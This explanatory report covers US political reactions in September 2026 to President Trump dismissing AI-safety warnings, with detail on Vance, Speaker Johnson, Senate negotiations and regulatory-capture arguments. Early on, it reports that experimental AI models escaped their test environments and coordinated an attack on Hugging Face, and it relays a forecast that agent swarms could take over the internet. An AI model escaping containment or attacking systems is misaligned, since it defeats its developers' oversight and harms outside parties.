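# Republican and Democratic reactions to Trump's September 2026 rejection of AI guardrails

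## What did Trump reject on 14 September 2026, and what had prompted it?

On Monday 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump spent much of the day writing about artificial intelligence on his social network, Truth Social. He called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and the data centers that run it, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In this debate, "guardrails" means any rule, test or technical limit that would keep AI from causing serious harm.

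Trump was responding to a warning from AI executives. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies had publicly agreed. Trump dismissed the warning on Monday, so anything American politicians said on Sunday could only be a reaction to the executives. After Trump's posts, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

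The dispute came seven weeks before midterm elections, when Trump's Republican Party held both chambers of Congress. Data centers were already a campaign issue. In the Associated Press (AP) report *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) described voters of both parties worrying about the effects on farmland, water and electricity bills, and candidates of both parties distancing themselves from projects that Trump continued to support.

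### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

The September alarm stemmed from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that some of its experimental models had broken out of their secure test environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site stores code. This comes from a brief account by the news agency AFP in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). People who worry about AI had long described systems acting together outside their developers' control, but mostly as a hypothetical. OpenAI's report gave them an actual case to cite.

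On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title refers to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. The essay opened with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and then named the dangers: loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He had made these points before, but his remedy was new. He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that spending on prevention was not enough, and that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that prevention could catch up.

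He gave two reasons, according to an AP report published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026): AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack in July. Extrapolating from that attack, Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more if nobody had put guardrails in place.

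TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* lists his demands as an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits, and guardrails coordinated between countries. He did not ask for a moratorium, a legally imposed halt to AI development, and he wrote that progress would still seem fast.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both voiced support that weekend. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". AP described all three men as wanting greater government oversight, but in the passage it quoted, Altman asked only for Washington to arrange coordination with other countries. A person familiar with the matter told AP that Altman and Trump had met days earlier, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas.

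### Trump in Ireland, 13 September

Trump was at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, for the Irish Open when reporters asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." He blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces" and said they were bringing up things that would not happen.

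AP reported that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. The closest quote in its story is "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", which he followed immediately with a "but" and the complaint about negative forces. That is closer to admitting that rules were possible than to wanting any. Still, his remarks on Sunday left some room for regulation, and a Republican who favored modest rules could have quoted him in support. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, argued instead that same weekend that if Amodei and the others thought the pace was dangerous, they could slow down by themselves.

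### The posts, claim by claim

Reese (2026), writing in *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, a newsletter openly hostile to Trump, counted seven posts on 14 September over almost ten hours, starting at 9:58 a.m. AFP counted six, but it first published its story at about 5:36 p.m. Washington time, when Reese's timeline also showed six, so the two counts probably do not conflict.

Trump's morning posts were about who controls AI and whether the government already had enough authority. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios story last updated around noon, quoted several of them, and none of the quotations includes the word "hoax". On Reese's timeline, the hoax claim became the main theme in the early afternoon.

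Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and later named himself "the Hoax Buster". He compared the fear to warnings about climate change, to the investigations during his first term into links to Russia, and to his two impeachments. He relied on these comparisons instead of an argument, and none of the reports quotes him disputing a technical point or mentioning Hugging Face. Calling a forecast a hoax is a claim about honesty, and someone could think Amodei's forecast badly wrong but sincere. Trump had one prominent ally in the industry, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had taken the milder view that AI's risks were overblown. Trump phoned him that Monday while Huang was recording a podcast interview. Huang put the call on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm.

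Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". AFP reported that he also called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". The accusation covered two groups with little in common: residents who oppose data centers near their homes over water or power bills, and Amodei, Altman and Musk, whose companies depend on data centers.

Beijing's public statements did not fit the claim well either. On the same Monday Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, criticized the calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering. A day earlier Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned that AI endangered China's national security. Beijing may still have welcomed the calls in private. Trump's underlying worry, that a country that slows down alone gives up its lead, also does not depend on Beijing's view of them. Amodei and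 Altman had both tried to address that worry by asking for international coordination. Trump instead said that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan noted that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Xi was due at the White House later that month.

Trump wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. Taken literally, this makes a person the safeguard, so it lasts only as long as that president's term. It also leaves open what the president would use to stop a company, which Trump partly addressed in another claim that morning.

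Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He added that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which AP read as a reference to Anthropic. In the same passage, he mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'" He did not name a law or an incident, and the White House did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment.

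This claim seems to conflict with Trump's talk of a hoax, since if nothing about AI is dangerous, it is hard to see what the administration had been stopping. The two are consistent if he meant that ordinary misconduct by companies is real but already under control, and that only the stories of machines taking over are invented. He never made that distinction himself, but it is the most coherent reading of the day's posts. On that reading, he rejected new limits on AI while boasting of the existing ones. A politician could agree with him that stories of robots marching into cities are invented and still ask whether the existing limits were adequate.

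In the early afternoon Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". People who share none of his politics were asking a similar question. Amodei offers an answer in his essay, where he argues that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which is a reason to want rules that bind every company and to doubt Sacks's advice that the companies simply stop.

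A less flattering reply is that the rules might not hurt Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had posted two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei acknowledged that his company's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a firm shapes the rules to suit itself. A critic who distrusts the companies' motives has reason to want the government to write the rules, but Trump, who was also suspicious, wanted no new rules from anyone.

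In the same afternoon post, Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites the week before, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

### What the government could already do

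Federal oversight of frontier models was only a few months old by September. On 2 June 2026, Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Truth Behind the AI Executive Order* (VCG, 2026), an anonymous fact-check from the day of the signing, noted that the order did not require companies to get a license or clear their models in advance.

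The government also had more coercive tools. The Department of Commerce (Commerce) administers export controls, which let the government require a license before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. ABC News reported that the administration had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The Pentagon had separately moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

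Trump's boast about regulatory power had some basis, since his government had already banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models for a time. The government had discretion to act, but the framework depended on the companies' consent, and Congress wrote export controls to govern what leaves the country, not to test whether a model is safe for Americans to use. Criminal law applies to AI companies as to any business, but mostly after someone has done harm. None of these powers gave Amodei what he was asking for, such as regular outside audits or a pace that binds every developer.

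### Who could change the rules

New and lasting duties for AI companies would need an act of Congress. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls which bills reach the floor, and members can force a vote over his objection only if a majority of the whole House signs a petition. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, which the Republicans could not reach without Democrats. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump's opposition on 14 September therefore mattered because a bill he disliked would need either a change of mind from him or a large revolt in his own party.

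The president could also act alone by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies and takes effect without a vote in Congress. The June framework was created this way. But an executive order has to rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing law already grants, and the next president can cancel it.

Congress had very little time to act. The House was due to leave Washington at the end of that week until early November, so a bill that did not reach the floor before then would have to wait until around the time of the elections. Superville and Tang wrote on 13 September that lawmakers agreed on the need for more guardrails, but that even narrow attempts to impose rules had failed over the years.

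## What did Vice President Vance say, and what was he cautious about?

Vance made his best-known remark on AI regulation just before Trump's posts. The journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) shared a video clip of it at 9:57 a.m. Washington time on Monday 14 September, and Reese's timeline puts Trump's first post at 9:58. Vance was therefore answering the AI executives' weekend warning and cannot have been defending the posts, although Stan's report lists him among those who backed Trump. Vance may well have known what Trump had told reporters in Ireland the day before.

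### The exchange with reporters

The fullest account is *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. A reporter asked Vance about worries over AI and the weekend's calls to pause it. Vance said the administration was concerned but wanted "to make sure that we regulate smartly." He added that AI obviously had both risks and benefits. Most politicians of either party would agree, but within hours Trump called the worst of those risks a hoax.

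Vance then said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI firms "begging the government to regulate them", and that it struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". He then added, "we just have to be careful about this", referring to the companies' request. He discussed AI itself elsewhere in his answers, in milder terms.

On China, Vance deferred to the president, who he said had "pretty consistently" described a long-term race. He wanted the United States to act smartly but "stay ahead of the curve." IANS noted that he did not explicitly endorse a pause. He did not explicitly rule one out either. The headline of Sunil (2026), *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, is therefore stronger than his quoted words, though it is a fair guess at what he meant.

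Asked whether Congress or the administration should take the lead, Vance said that ideally the two would agree on "any regulatory regime", so that "we actually are able to make it stick" and there would be real consensus behind it. This makes legal sense, since a law is harder to undo than an executive order. Vance differed most from Trump on this point. Over the next few hours, Trump claimed that existing powers and his own leadership were enough, which would make an agreement with Congress unnecessary.

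But Vance's condition that both branches agree on any rules would also let the president block them, and by that evening Trump had said he wanted none. In the remarks IANS quoted, Vance named no bill, agency or test that he favored, so his openness to regulation committed him to very little.

Reporters also pressed him on whether Americans should be frightened. In IANS's paraphrase, he said the administration wanted to stay on top of the risks and that AI had downsides, as other technologies do. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像"特洛伊木马"，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), drew on CBS for a fuller version, in which he said that new technology always brings risks along with rewards and that Americans have no need to fear AI. He accepted that the danger was real but treated AI as one more new technology, which Amodei disputes. People worry that AI will escape its makers' control, a worry they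 don't have about cars or power tools.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Vance compared the companies' offer to accept regulation to the Trojan horse, a gift with soldiers hidden inside. IANS noted that he neither named a company nor explained what he thought the firms hoped to gain.

A subheading in the US edition of Korea's Herald Business, *미 밴스 부통령 "AI 업계의 규제강화 요구, 트로이 목마 같아"* (2026), presented Vance's Trojan horse remark as criticism of established AI companies that profit when new rules make it harder to enter the market. This regulatory-capture argument was already circulating among Trump's technology advisers. In August, David Sacks had criticized a proposal, supported by Amodei and Altman, for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's federally supervised self-regulatory body. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up*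 (2026), a summary of the podcast episode in which Sacks made this criticism, puts it under the heading of regulatory capture.

The argument starts from the cost of obeying rules, much of which is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors and a testing team whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose new audit rules cost each developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but it would use up all the money of a start-up that has raised $50 million. The large company can afford the audits, and the start-up never becomes a rival.

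Established firms can also shape what the rules require. Officials who need to define a safe model have to ask people who understand models, and most of those people work for the leading companies or used to. The resulting standard may closely resemble what those companies already do. If the government also requires a license, it can keep newcomers out altogether. On this view, a firm that lobbies for regulation can sincerely want it and still end up with less competition as a result.

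Concern about regulatory capture also connects Vance's suspicion to his point about China. According to Summify's summary of the same August episode (2026), the hosts argued that regulatory capture could hand leadership in AI to China. A few protected firms facing less competition may have less reason to improve, which could let a foreign rival gain ground.

Trump and Vance both found it odd that an industry would ask for rules, as the conservative blogger sundance (2026) noted in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation*. But Trump's suspicion was different. In his post, which came after Vance's remark, he wrote that the rules could drive the companies into bankruptcy, whereas the capture argument works only if the rules leave the big companies better off. A critic has to choose between these arguments, because the same rules can hardly do both.

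The best reply to the capture argument is that a company's motive does not determine whether a rule is good. An airline with an excellent maintenance record would gain if the government imposed strict maintenance standards on every carrier, but so would all airline passengers. The dangers Amodei describes come from the most capable AI models, which only a handful of very rich companies can afford to train. A law could apply only to those models, leaving start-ups untouched, and could make auditors answer to the government instead of the firms they inspect. A limit on the pace of frontier development would also first restrict the companies already at the frontier, including Amodei's. Amodei disputed the capture charge in an August essay, according to Summify.

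The reply does not fully answer the worry. A law that applies only above a certain size would reach a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders, and a mandatory pace for every developer could freeze the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. The capture argument is therefore a good reason to care about who writes the rules and where the thresholds are set, but a poor reason to have no rules. Vance's remarks that Monday about being careful and regulating smartly fit better with writing the rules carefully than with having none.

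### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

By 16 September the news agency ANI was reporting a second, much sharper set of remarks Vance had made on the *All-In* podcast. He had a sympathetic audience there. Sacks is one of the hosts, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described the show's circle of technology investors as a direct source of ideas and staff for the White House. Trump's phone call to Jensen Huang on 14 September had also interrupted an *All-In* event. Shortly before, after former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly about AI, the hosts had spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

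According to ANI's transcription in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), Vance asked why people at the frontier of AI were throwing up their hands, announcing that they had built Frankenstein, and proposing a "one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence" as the solution. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," and said that if it was too late for that, they should build defenses against the monster. He ended by telling companies to "look inward" rather than come to the government for regulation.

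In between, Vance largely withdrew the Trojan horse charge as it applied to Amodei. He said he did not know Amodei well but had read everything he had said in recent weeks, and that everyone Vance knew described Amodei as very earnest. "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this", Vance said. He was partly relaying other people's opinion, but gave no sign of doubting it. Trump had mocked Amodei as a pretender that same week, and the hosts Vance was speaking to had just described the warnings as a campaign.

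Vance's complaint had shifted from the companies' motives to their conduct. Part of it is hard to answer, because people who keep building a product they believe may be catastrophic owe an explanation. Amodei's explanation is the race between companies, which Vance did not address in the remarks ANI quoted. By saying "stop," Vance also went further than Amodei, who had asked only for a slower pace. He probably meant it as a dare, since stopping would give up the lead over China that he had said on Monday the United States must keep.

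"One-world governance" was an imprecise description of what the executives wanted. Only one of Amodei's proposals, international coordination, extends beyond the United States, and agreement between governments is very different from a world government.

Vance's most specific point was about hacking. He said Anthropic's newest models had produced a "cyber hacking tool", and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it were "being denied access to it". He did not name a model, but the description fits Mythos. According to Basu, Mythos had alarmed the White House enough in May that officials considered reviewing frontier models before release. Anthropic had announced in April that it would give Mythos only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Companies that were not selected had a real grievance, but a model that can find holes in a company's software will find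 them for anyone who runs it, so giving defenders wide access would also give it to attackers. The administration is also in an awkward position to criticize restricted access, because it temporarily banned an Anthropic model itself.

### The COVID-19 comparison

Vance returned to the subject around the start of October. On 2 October, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that he had compared the frenzy around AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the official response to the COVID-19 pandemic (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). Another Russian newspaper, AiF, reported the comparison the same day (*Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией COVID-19*, 2026).

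Many Republicans remember pandemic measures such as closed schools and vaccine mandates as frightened officials taking powers they should not have had. If Vance meant the comparison that way, it was his third objection to regulation. The first two faulted the companies, for scheming and for irresponsibility, while this one faulted public fear and the governments that act on it. That would bring him closer to Trump than anything he had said in September. But the virus killed more than a million Americans, so even this comparison concerns an overreaction to a real danger. Reports in Russian are weak evidence of his tone, and the Frankenstein remarks are better evidence of what he thought.

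### Caution, loyalty or ambition

Reporters and commentators described Vance quite differently. Some heard caution about AI, and there is evidence of it from before the September alarm. In a podcast interview reported at the start of the month, he told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centers. He was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, which are separate concerns from Amodei's fears of cyberattacks and of losing control. When Vance addressed Amodei's fears two weeks later, he acknowledged the risk in one sentence and spent most of his time on the people asking for rules.

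Others, including Stan and Sunil, put Vance on Trump's side. They are mostly right about what he thought the government should do next. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, he distrusted the industry's appeal, and by 16 September he was telling companies to solve the problem themselves, much as Sacks had the weekend before. But he disagreed with Trump about the facts. Vance said that the risks were real and that Amodei was sincere, and Trump denied both. A Republican member of Congress who wanted modest safety rules could have quoted Vance's Monday remarks in support, at least until the *All-In* interview.

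Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, an analysis for the left-leaning magazine Salon, called the vice president's performance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. "Half-skeptical" is accurate, because the Frankenstein line gives voters who fear AI someone to blame but gives AI investors no new law to worry about. That is useful to a politician who expects to need both groups.

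"Act" is harder to establish because it is a claim about what Vance privately believes. He was not openly running for president. Roll Call's *Vance sidesteps endorsing Thune to continue as leader* (2026) described him on 3 September as coy about his plans for 2028, when Trump had been floating a legally questionable third term. A vice president has good reason to avoid contradicting the president in that situation whether or not he plans to run, so Vance's care around Trump is weak evidence that he does. His interest in AI also predates September. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) credited him with a doctrine in June, while noting that it was unclear how it might translate into policy.

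## How far did Speaker Johnson defer to the White House?

Unlike Vance, Mike Johnson could decide whether the House voted on AI rules. In *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the Associated Press wrote that Johnson had "largely deferred to the White House". Newsday published that story at 12:02 a.m. on Tuesday 15 September, hours before Johnson returned to the subject at a press conference. AP therefore probably based its judgment on the television interviews he gave on Sunday 13 September, before Trump had posted anything.

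### What he had wanted before September

Johnson disliked AI rules before Trump's second term. In September 2024, he told Axios (2024) that he wanted Congress to stay out of the way on AI and was wary of "red tape". Axios traced this partly to Johnson's conversations with people such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a vocal Trump supporter.

By the spring of 2026, Johnson's tone had changed. On 20 March, the day the Trump administration released a framework for national AI legislation, he and four other House Republicans said in a joint statement that to "beat China in the global AI race, Congress must take action" (*House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). They also promised to work "across the aisle" (Salcedo, *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*, 2026). On 3 June, Johnson was "very optimistic" about a framework that Jay Obernolte,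 a California Republican, was leading, and said the work was "moving along rapidly now" (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, 2026).

Johnson cited the race with China as a reason for Congress to act in March, when the White House was asking for a law, and as a reason to hold back in September. This is about the best evidence that he takes his lead from the president. But he may have wanted a light national law all along. In June he described the goal as a framework that "does not over-regulate and stifle innovation", which is consistent with objecting to rules written during a week of alarm.

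### CNN and NBC, 13 September

On CNN, Jake Tapper asked Johnson about the AI executives' call for a slowdown. Johnson replied that they were "the ones that are pushing the frontier" and that if they wanted to slow down, "that's fine" (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts AI Regulation Question*). But he said Congress had to resist "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He called Congress "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" and said the companies disagreed with one another about guardrails (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

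Johnson planned to "get them all in a room at the same time" and agree on the guardrails, which he called the only way to do it. That wording comes from *Mike Johnson And The Sunday Shows Ensh\*ttify America Together* (Mora, 2026), a hostile recap on the blog Wonkette.

Johnson was more forthcoming on NBC, where he said "we have to put up some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI would not run away, while keeping the country's edge over China. He also said he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had a solution". None of his other reported remarks that month came closer to promising legislation. A day later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a president like himself.

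The condition was hard to meet, though. If the companies have to agree before Congress has a solution, any one of them can block a law, which is a power few industries have over their own regulation.

His "emergency moratorium" was also not what House Democrats had requested. In a letter circulating that Friday, they asked him to keep the House in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards", according to Solender (2026), in *Scoop: Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*. They named two bills with Republican co-sponsors, and neither would halt AI development:

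- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require that humans keep some way to slow or shut down AI systems.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and the same Jay Obernolte, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explained.

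### Would a halt hand China the lead?

Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." This is a strong argument against a moratorium imposed by one country alone. If American companies are less than a year ahead and stop for a year, Chinese companies that keep working will catch up.

The argument is much weaker against measures smaller than a halt, a distinction Johnson did not make. If a safety test delays each release by a month while the company trains its next model, customers get every model a month late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. On the same Sunday, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for a slower pace of development. That would be a bigger setback than a test and a smaller one than a halt, with its size depending on how long the slowdown lasted and whether China joined in.

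It is also hard to reconcile with his "that's fine". If every leading American company slowed down by choice, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to. Johnson could answer that companies can drop a voluntary slowdown as soon as China gets close, while repealing a law takes another act of Congress. That is a real advantage, though Congress could write an expiry date into the law. Or he may have expected the companies not to slow down.

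### "They can self-police"

Johnson spoke about AI again at a press conference on Tuesday 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Roll Call reported that he said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", and that they should slow down if they wanted to. Sacks had argued the same thing on Saturday night, and Phifer had noticed the resemblance in Johnson's remarks on Sunday.

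This argument has some merit. The companies understand their systems better than congressional staff do, and nothing obliges them to release models as fast as they can. According to Phifer, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed slowing down by that Sunday, so it is fair to ask why they had not yet slowed down themselves.

The reply is Amodei's point about the race to the bottom, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Two companies can therefore keep racing even if each would rather they both slowed down. Public statements of support don't fix this, because neither company can be sure the other will keep its word. A rule that binds both companies could fix it if outsiders checked that they complied.

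The companies also can't necessarily solve the problem with a private contract, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law. Even the self-regulation Johnson wanted might therefore need some help from the government.

Members of Congress came closest to replying on Wednesday 16 September. Lieu, Trahan and two other Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough, according to Stan (2026), in *"Action, not vacation": House Democrats push AI votes*. Their objection differs from Amodei's, because a company that audits itself can miss a problem or play it down even if it faces no competition.

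On 28 September Johnson added a legal argument in an interview with Fox Business. In the excerpts his office published as *Speaker Johnson: This Election is a Contrast Between Common Sense and Crazy* (2026), he said that companies had a responsibility to make safe products, and that product liability laws and "a labyrinth of federal regulations" already applied to them. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Amodei was worried about an attack that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

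### What Congress did not know

At Tuesday's press conference Johnson also defended the House's record. A bipartisan AI task force he had set up published a 273-page report in December 2024, and he said lawmakers would not be "caught flat-footed" because of it. He added that "we're right there where we need to be."

Moments later, Johnson said Congress could not turn the report's recommendations into a law regulating AI because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like" (Shutt, 2026, *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*). He said members of Congress were not inside the frontier labs and the technology had advanced many steps since the report. In June he had told reporters that Obernolte's group had been working on a framework for well over a year.

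Johnson was probably right that Congress lacked current information, but that is a reason to get it. House Democrats had asked him in August to call the heads of AI companies to testify, according to Stan. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish some of the information he said lawmakers lacked. Waiting until Congress understands the technology makes sense only if someone is working to understand it, and Johnson left that work to the companies.

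### The recess

Johnson refused a request to keep the House in session. His spokesperson gave Solender no comment on it on 11 September, and Johnson dismissed it in person on Tuesday 15 September. By Wednesday, 107 House Democrats had signed the letter, but he signaled that day that the recess would go ahead. He then canceled Thursday's votes, according to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* (2026), so the House left earlier than planned. It was due back on 9 November.

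By 3 September, more than a week before Amodei's essay, House Republicans had dropped the last two weeks of votes scheduled before the midterms and settled on a one-week September session, according to Roll Call's *House plans quick September exit* (2026). The AI dispute therefore did not cause the recess, and Johnson had several reasons to send members home that were unrelated to Trump's views on AI. Republican leaders hoped that more time at home would help their most vulnerable members keep their seats, Shutt wrote. She added that by leaving a day early, the House avoided a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which Republican Thomas Massie could have forced on Thursday.

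Still, the September calendar had originally included those two weeks. Johnson could have met the Democrats part of the way just by restoring them.

Johnson did bring one bill about the AI industry to a vote that week. On 16 September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, from Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, which is meant to make companies that build large data centers responsible for the electricity and grid upgrades they need. Johnson's office celebrated the vote in *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). In *House Passes 70+ Bills This Week, Including Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), published the next day, his office counted more than 70 bills passed that week. Such totals usually consist mostly of bills that few members oppose, so the House had less time available than the number suggests. Still, it held no vote on AI safety that week.

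In Johnson's defense, scheduling the FRONTIER Act would probably not have produced a law that autumn. Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. The act might have failed in the House, and if it had passed, it would still have needed the Senate's approval and Trump's signature. But by not scheduling it, Johnson spared House Republicans from having to vote, seven weeks before an election, for or against a position the president had just taken, whether or not that was his aim.

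### What he deferred on

Trump's posts changed Johnson's position only slightly. Johnson opposed a moratorium before and after them, citing China each time, and had already told Americans on Sunday not to panic. In the reported remarks he never called the danger a hoax, and calling a fear "overstated" concedes that there is something to fear.

Johnson's interest in rules faded. On Sunday he said "we have to put up some guardrails" and offered a vote if someone found a solution. By Tuesday he was stressing that the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and on 28 September he referred to "the supposed guardrail". He still said then that "we have to strike the right balance", so he had moved toward Trump's position without fully adopting it.

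Johnson deferred mainly to the companies on what any rules should contain. He thought they knew more than Congress, and he wanted them to agree on guardrails first. The main exception was their request for more government oversight, which he would not accept.

Johnson deferred to Trump on who should take the initiative, but he did more than follow. On Sunday, before the posts, he had publicly proposed a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and AI executives. On Tuesday he said that he and Trump "are summoning" the executives to the White House, possibly within a week. By 25 September, ABC News' *Trump, House Speaker Johnson expected to meet with tech CEOs on AI* (2026) reported that the meeting was planned for the following week. It took place on 29 September, two weeks after Johnson's Tuesday statement. The day before the meeting, Johnson said he had raised it with the president several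 times. If so, he helped bring about a meeting between Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, and the people warning about it.

Johnson said Trump was "the only one that has the gravitas" to bring the executives together. But House committees can subpoena witnesses and question them in public under oath without the president's help. Johnson chose a meeting that Trump would host, and afterward promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

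## Which other Republicans agreed with Trump, and which did not?

Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was negotiating an AI safety bill when Trump posted, and he was still negotiating it the next day. He was one of four Republican senators openly seeking AI legislation in mid-September, along with Ted Cruz of Texas, Josh Hawley of Missouri and John Kennedy of Louisiana. In the remarks that Roll Call and the Associated Press quoted that week, none of the four repeated Trump's word "hoax" or disputed it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican senator who was retiring, disputed it.

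Republicans gave much more support to Trump's position that Congress should add no new limits on AI than to his claim that the danger was invented. Kennedy saw "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, the day after the posts. Some may have agreed with Trump, while others may have wanted to avoid opposing him seven weeks before an election or thought no bill could pass.

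### The bill Thune was negotiating

Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and with Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. They had not published a text. The best account of the terms comes from Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of 11 September based mainly on Senate aides and a lobbyist. The bill would cover only the most capable models, and the negotiators were discussing three main provisions:

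- A "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks".
- A government power to block the release of a model it considers unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state laws, for certain risks. One aide's example was someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

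The Commerce Department would handle at least part of the enforcement. The senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

If a company's own tests showed that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the company might have to pay after an attack under the liability law that Johnson relied on. The draft would let the commerce secretary ask, before anyone was hurt, what the company had done about the problem, and the government might be able to stop the release. Trump said that he already had "tremendous" regulatory power over these companies. The draft would give the government an explicit power to block unsafe models, but it would also let a judge review its use.

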